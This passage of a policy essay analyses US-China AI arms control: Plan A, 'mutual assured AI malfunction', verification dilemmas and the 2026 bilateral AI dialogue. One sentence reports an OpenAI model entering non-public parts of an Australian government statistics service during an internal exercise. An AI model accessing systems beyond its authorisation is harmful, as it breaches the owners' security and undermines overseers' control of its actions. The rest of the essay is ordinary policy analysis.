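A collapse of the deal would be dangerous because countries would have kept building data centres while it was in force. Kokotajlo thinks states returning to the race might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they stopped, so the race would be faster than the one they had avoided. Plan A's solution is to put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal failed, each country would destroy its own machines before its rival could seize them. This makes some sense as game theory, but Congress might be reluctant to pay for data centres that the Chinese army could easily reach.

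If collapse is the greater danger, inspectors should worry about false alarms as much as missed violations. A fairly small violation helped end the INF Treaty, and an AI agreement could end over a suspicious power reading even if nobody cheated.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Even if governments adopt it, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He still prefers the plan because he expects the alternatives to be worse. These estimates come from people who want the plan adopted, and there is no record of similar forecasts to judge them by.

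Time may also be short. Kokotajlo and Rodriguez discussed a president who faces the choice in 2028 or 2029. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. If that is right, the president would be deciding too late.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

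In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to restrain the race without a treaty. They argued that no great power would let a rival gain permanent dominance through AI. It would first sabotage the rival's project, beginning with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps bombing the data centres. Since every government could expect this, none would try to win outright. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the situation among the leading AI powers.

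Sabotage is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to sign a treaty or admit inspectors. But a government that relies on it still has to know that a dangerous project exists, where it is, and how close it is to success. That is much the same information a treaty's inspectors need, and the government has to get it without the host's help. A mistake may also be far more dangerous than the wasted visit that follows a false alarm under a treaty, because bombing a harmless data centre in a nuclear-armed country may start a war.

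Sabotage also has to work reliably to deter cheating. In the earlier deterrence example, a decisive technology was worth 100 to the cheat and the penalty for getting caught was 4. If the rival is certain to detect the project but sabotage stops it only half the time, the cheat can still expect to gain 0.5 × 100 − 4, or 46. The penalty would have to be above 50 to deter the cheat, which in practice might mean a threat of war.

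The threat of sabotage gives each side a reason to bury its data centres or spread them out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognised some of these dangers and recommended building data centres far from cities and making projects more transparent, so that governments would be less likely to attack by mistake. Such transparency begins to resemble a verification agreement. The threat of sabotage can also support a treaty, because a treaty needs some response to a violator that ignores sanctions. The MIRI draft already allows its coalition to disrupt dangerous projects.

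### Would Beijing cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg put the likelihood that a treaty would restrain the most advanced AI work in autocracies at "essentially zero". Their evidence about China is mostly about trade, where they argue that Beijing has long enjoyed the benefits of agreements while avoiding the obligations. Their arms-control examples come from other countries, mainly Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union.

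Neither case fits their argument perfectly. The other powers knew that Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty, as Dodge and Hochberg point out, but lacked the will to respond. Better inspection would not have helped, which supports Iklé's warning about what happens after detection. The Soviet record is mixed. Moscow cheated on the biological weapons ban, which had no inspectors, but destroyed its missiles under the INF Treaty, which gave inspectors a great deal of access. The comparison suggests that inspectors' access matters.

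Their most convincing point is that China would find it easier to break a treaty than the United States would. This is a serious problem for verification because the methods ready today depend mostly on people willing to talk, and the Chinese government controls the courts and the press. An agreement would need physical checks in both countries, such as inspectors' own power meters, and the technical checks still need work. Washington could also cheat. The classification rules that protect other weapons projects would also cover a secret American programme on a military base, and Beijing would have good reason to demand access.

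Dodge and Hochberg also think AI is unsuited to a treaty that counts weapons and caps their number. Inspectors can count chips, but every year the count becomes a less reliable measure of what an AI can do. The best reply is that governments should use the count as a warning sign and regularly revise the number that triggers it.

Dodge and Hochberg also cite President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, announced in 1953, which shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. Some of the technology and trained staff later helped weapons programmes. They conclude that sharing under an international framework spreads a dual-use technology without controlling it. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty has a better record, but its inspectors can visit a reactor and account for the fuel, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. The objection is therefore strong against Plan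 A but much weaker against MIRI's draft, which would restrict research instead of publishing it.

### Would Washington give up its lead?

If China wants AI arms control because it is behind, as Dodge and Hochberg think, the United States has less reason to sign. Kokotajlo replies that AI threatens the country that owns it far more than nuclear weapons do. A president can be fairly sure that American warheads won't turn on the United States, and can't easily use them to become a dictator. Kokotajlo thinks neither is true of superintelligence. This is a good reason for Americans to slow down, but only if their leaders believe it. A president who expects to stay in control of the technology may see the concentration of power as a benefit.

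Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he has in mind to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Officials would talk constantly instead of signing a document and going home. He notes that the allies distrusted each other and that Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the American bomb project. The alliance shows that rivals can work together closely, but both countries were already fighting Germany, so they didn't need persuading that Germany was dangerous.

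He has also changed his mind about who should move first, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that much Chinese progress builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Dodge and Hochberg unintentionally support this when they complain that DeepSeek almost certainly trained its model on the output of Western ones. If Chinese companies depend that heavily on American models, they would have less to copy once American progress slowed. They could still close the existing gap, which Scher and colleagues put at about six months, and might then take the lead. An American president who regulated first would be risking that lead on an estimate of how much Chinese companies can do alone.

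### When inspection looks like spying

A treaty might fail even if both governments wanted it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the usual problems of verification could make one another worse. The inspected country worries that monitoring data will reveal its secrets, so it restricts what it provides. The other country is then less sure that nobody is cheating. Its domestic critics use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, as critics did during the test-ban talks of 1963. Meeting the higher standard requires more access, which makes the inspected country more worried about spying.

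AI could speed up this cycle. A series of routine reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and breakdown records might show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and power data. The inspected country must also consider what a rival might learn from the same records using future AI. Better analysis helps inspectors detect cheating, but it also makes every piece of data more sensitive, so better technology could leave the two sides further from agreement.

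Daley's main remedy is monitoring that shows inspectors whether a country is complying and little else. The inspected country should be able to check what the equipment collected, what inspectors kept and what they passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says it remains conjecture whether this could work against a determined state. Britain and Norway built a warhead detector for the same purpose but never fully solved the problem of how to trust it.

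Under Plan A, companies would publish research, so states would have less reason to keep inspectors away from it. States would still have military and intelligence work to protect, and some of that work may use the same data centres.

Daley also suggests a more modest agreement based on reciprocal warning. Each country would declare training runs above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor them. The agreement wouldn't cap the AI's capabilities or require either side to stop, but it would make surprises less likely. He recommends agreeing in advance on responses to a violation, such as more inspections or the suspension of market access. Warnings also have to arrive during training, because it is too late once a model is finished and somebody has copied it.

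An agreement that only provides warning of huge training runs is easier to accept than a ban, and it might prevent the kind of panic that Khrushchev's boasts about missiles caused. But warning doesn't stop a training run by itself. A government that learns of one in another country still has to decide whether to protest, speed up its own work, or attack. If a single successful run would cause all the harm, warning helps only if that government has a response that works in time.

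Daley thinks this bargain is most likely when neither side expects a small lead to last. A leading country that believed it was about to gain a permanent advantage would refuse, because advance notice would only help its rival interfere. The agreement is therefore hardest to reach when warning would be most valuable.

### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in 2026, after holding none since May 2024. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place that September, as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold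 first dialogue on AI* (2026).

On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which it calls "super intelligence". The two countries also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both points the next day in nearly the same words (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side had explained what counts as an incident or what it would have to tell the other.

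Two months later, Elias Mercer still found no public information about who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, as he reported in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details would matter in an incident like the one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an American attack, and the public agreement doesn't settle whether Washington would have to warn Beijing.

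Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides in the dialogue to also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The governments had promised another exchange by November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for overall relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said at the wider summit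 that day that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. As of early December, neither government seems to have announced a separate November session of the AI dialogue.

The day after the meeting, Bessent reported its most substantial result, that both leaders want a human involved before any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. It would restrict how armed forces use AI but would not stop either country from building more powerful systems. Outsiders would also find compliance very hard to check, as Altmann warned about a similar rule for armed robots.

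The two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other about incidents they haven't defined, and, by Bessent's account, to keep humans in charge of major military action. But they have not agreed to limit training, research or chips, and no inspector has the right to visit a data centre in either country. Talks could still lead to limits, as they did with the test-ban and missile treaties.

The competition over chips continued throughout. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including those on its use of chips in overseas data centres. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips, but he also sees it buying fewer American ones as it tries to replace them. That matters for any future treaty because tracking chips from the factory works best while a few companies outside China make nearly all of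 them. The export controls may give the United States more time, but they may also give China a reason to build a chip industry that inspectors would find harder to track.

Analysts mostly expect modest results from the US-China dialogue on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular meetings between technical experts, without requiring the two sides to trade concessions. It cites the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who doesn't expect the dialogue to deal with arms control but hopes it could define red lines for a crisis. Brookings considers even red lines too ambitious for now. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that neither government has an institution that combines the skill to test AI models with authority over national security and access to top leaders. As a result, there might be nobody able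 to carry out even a good agreement.

Practical cooperation has some support in China too. Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that cooperation should continue alongside competition. Xiao is deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The article is evidence that Chinese experts can make this case publicly, but not that their government would admit inspectors.

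On 24 November, twelve researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on how to turn broad promises about AI into specific, checkable claims. They consider checks based on oversight, technical proof and computing infrastructure, and want the two countries to develop methods that both can trust. Some of these methods are much closer to ready than others, and all would need more testing and the involvement of governments and companies. The Group of Scientific Experts did similar groundwork for the test-ban treaty, and it took two decades even though it had an official mandate from the start, which the twelve researchers lack.
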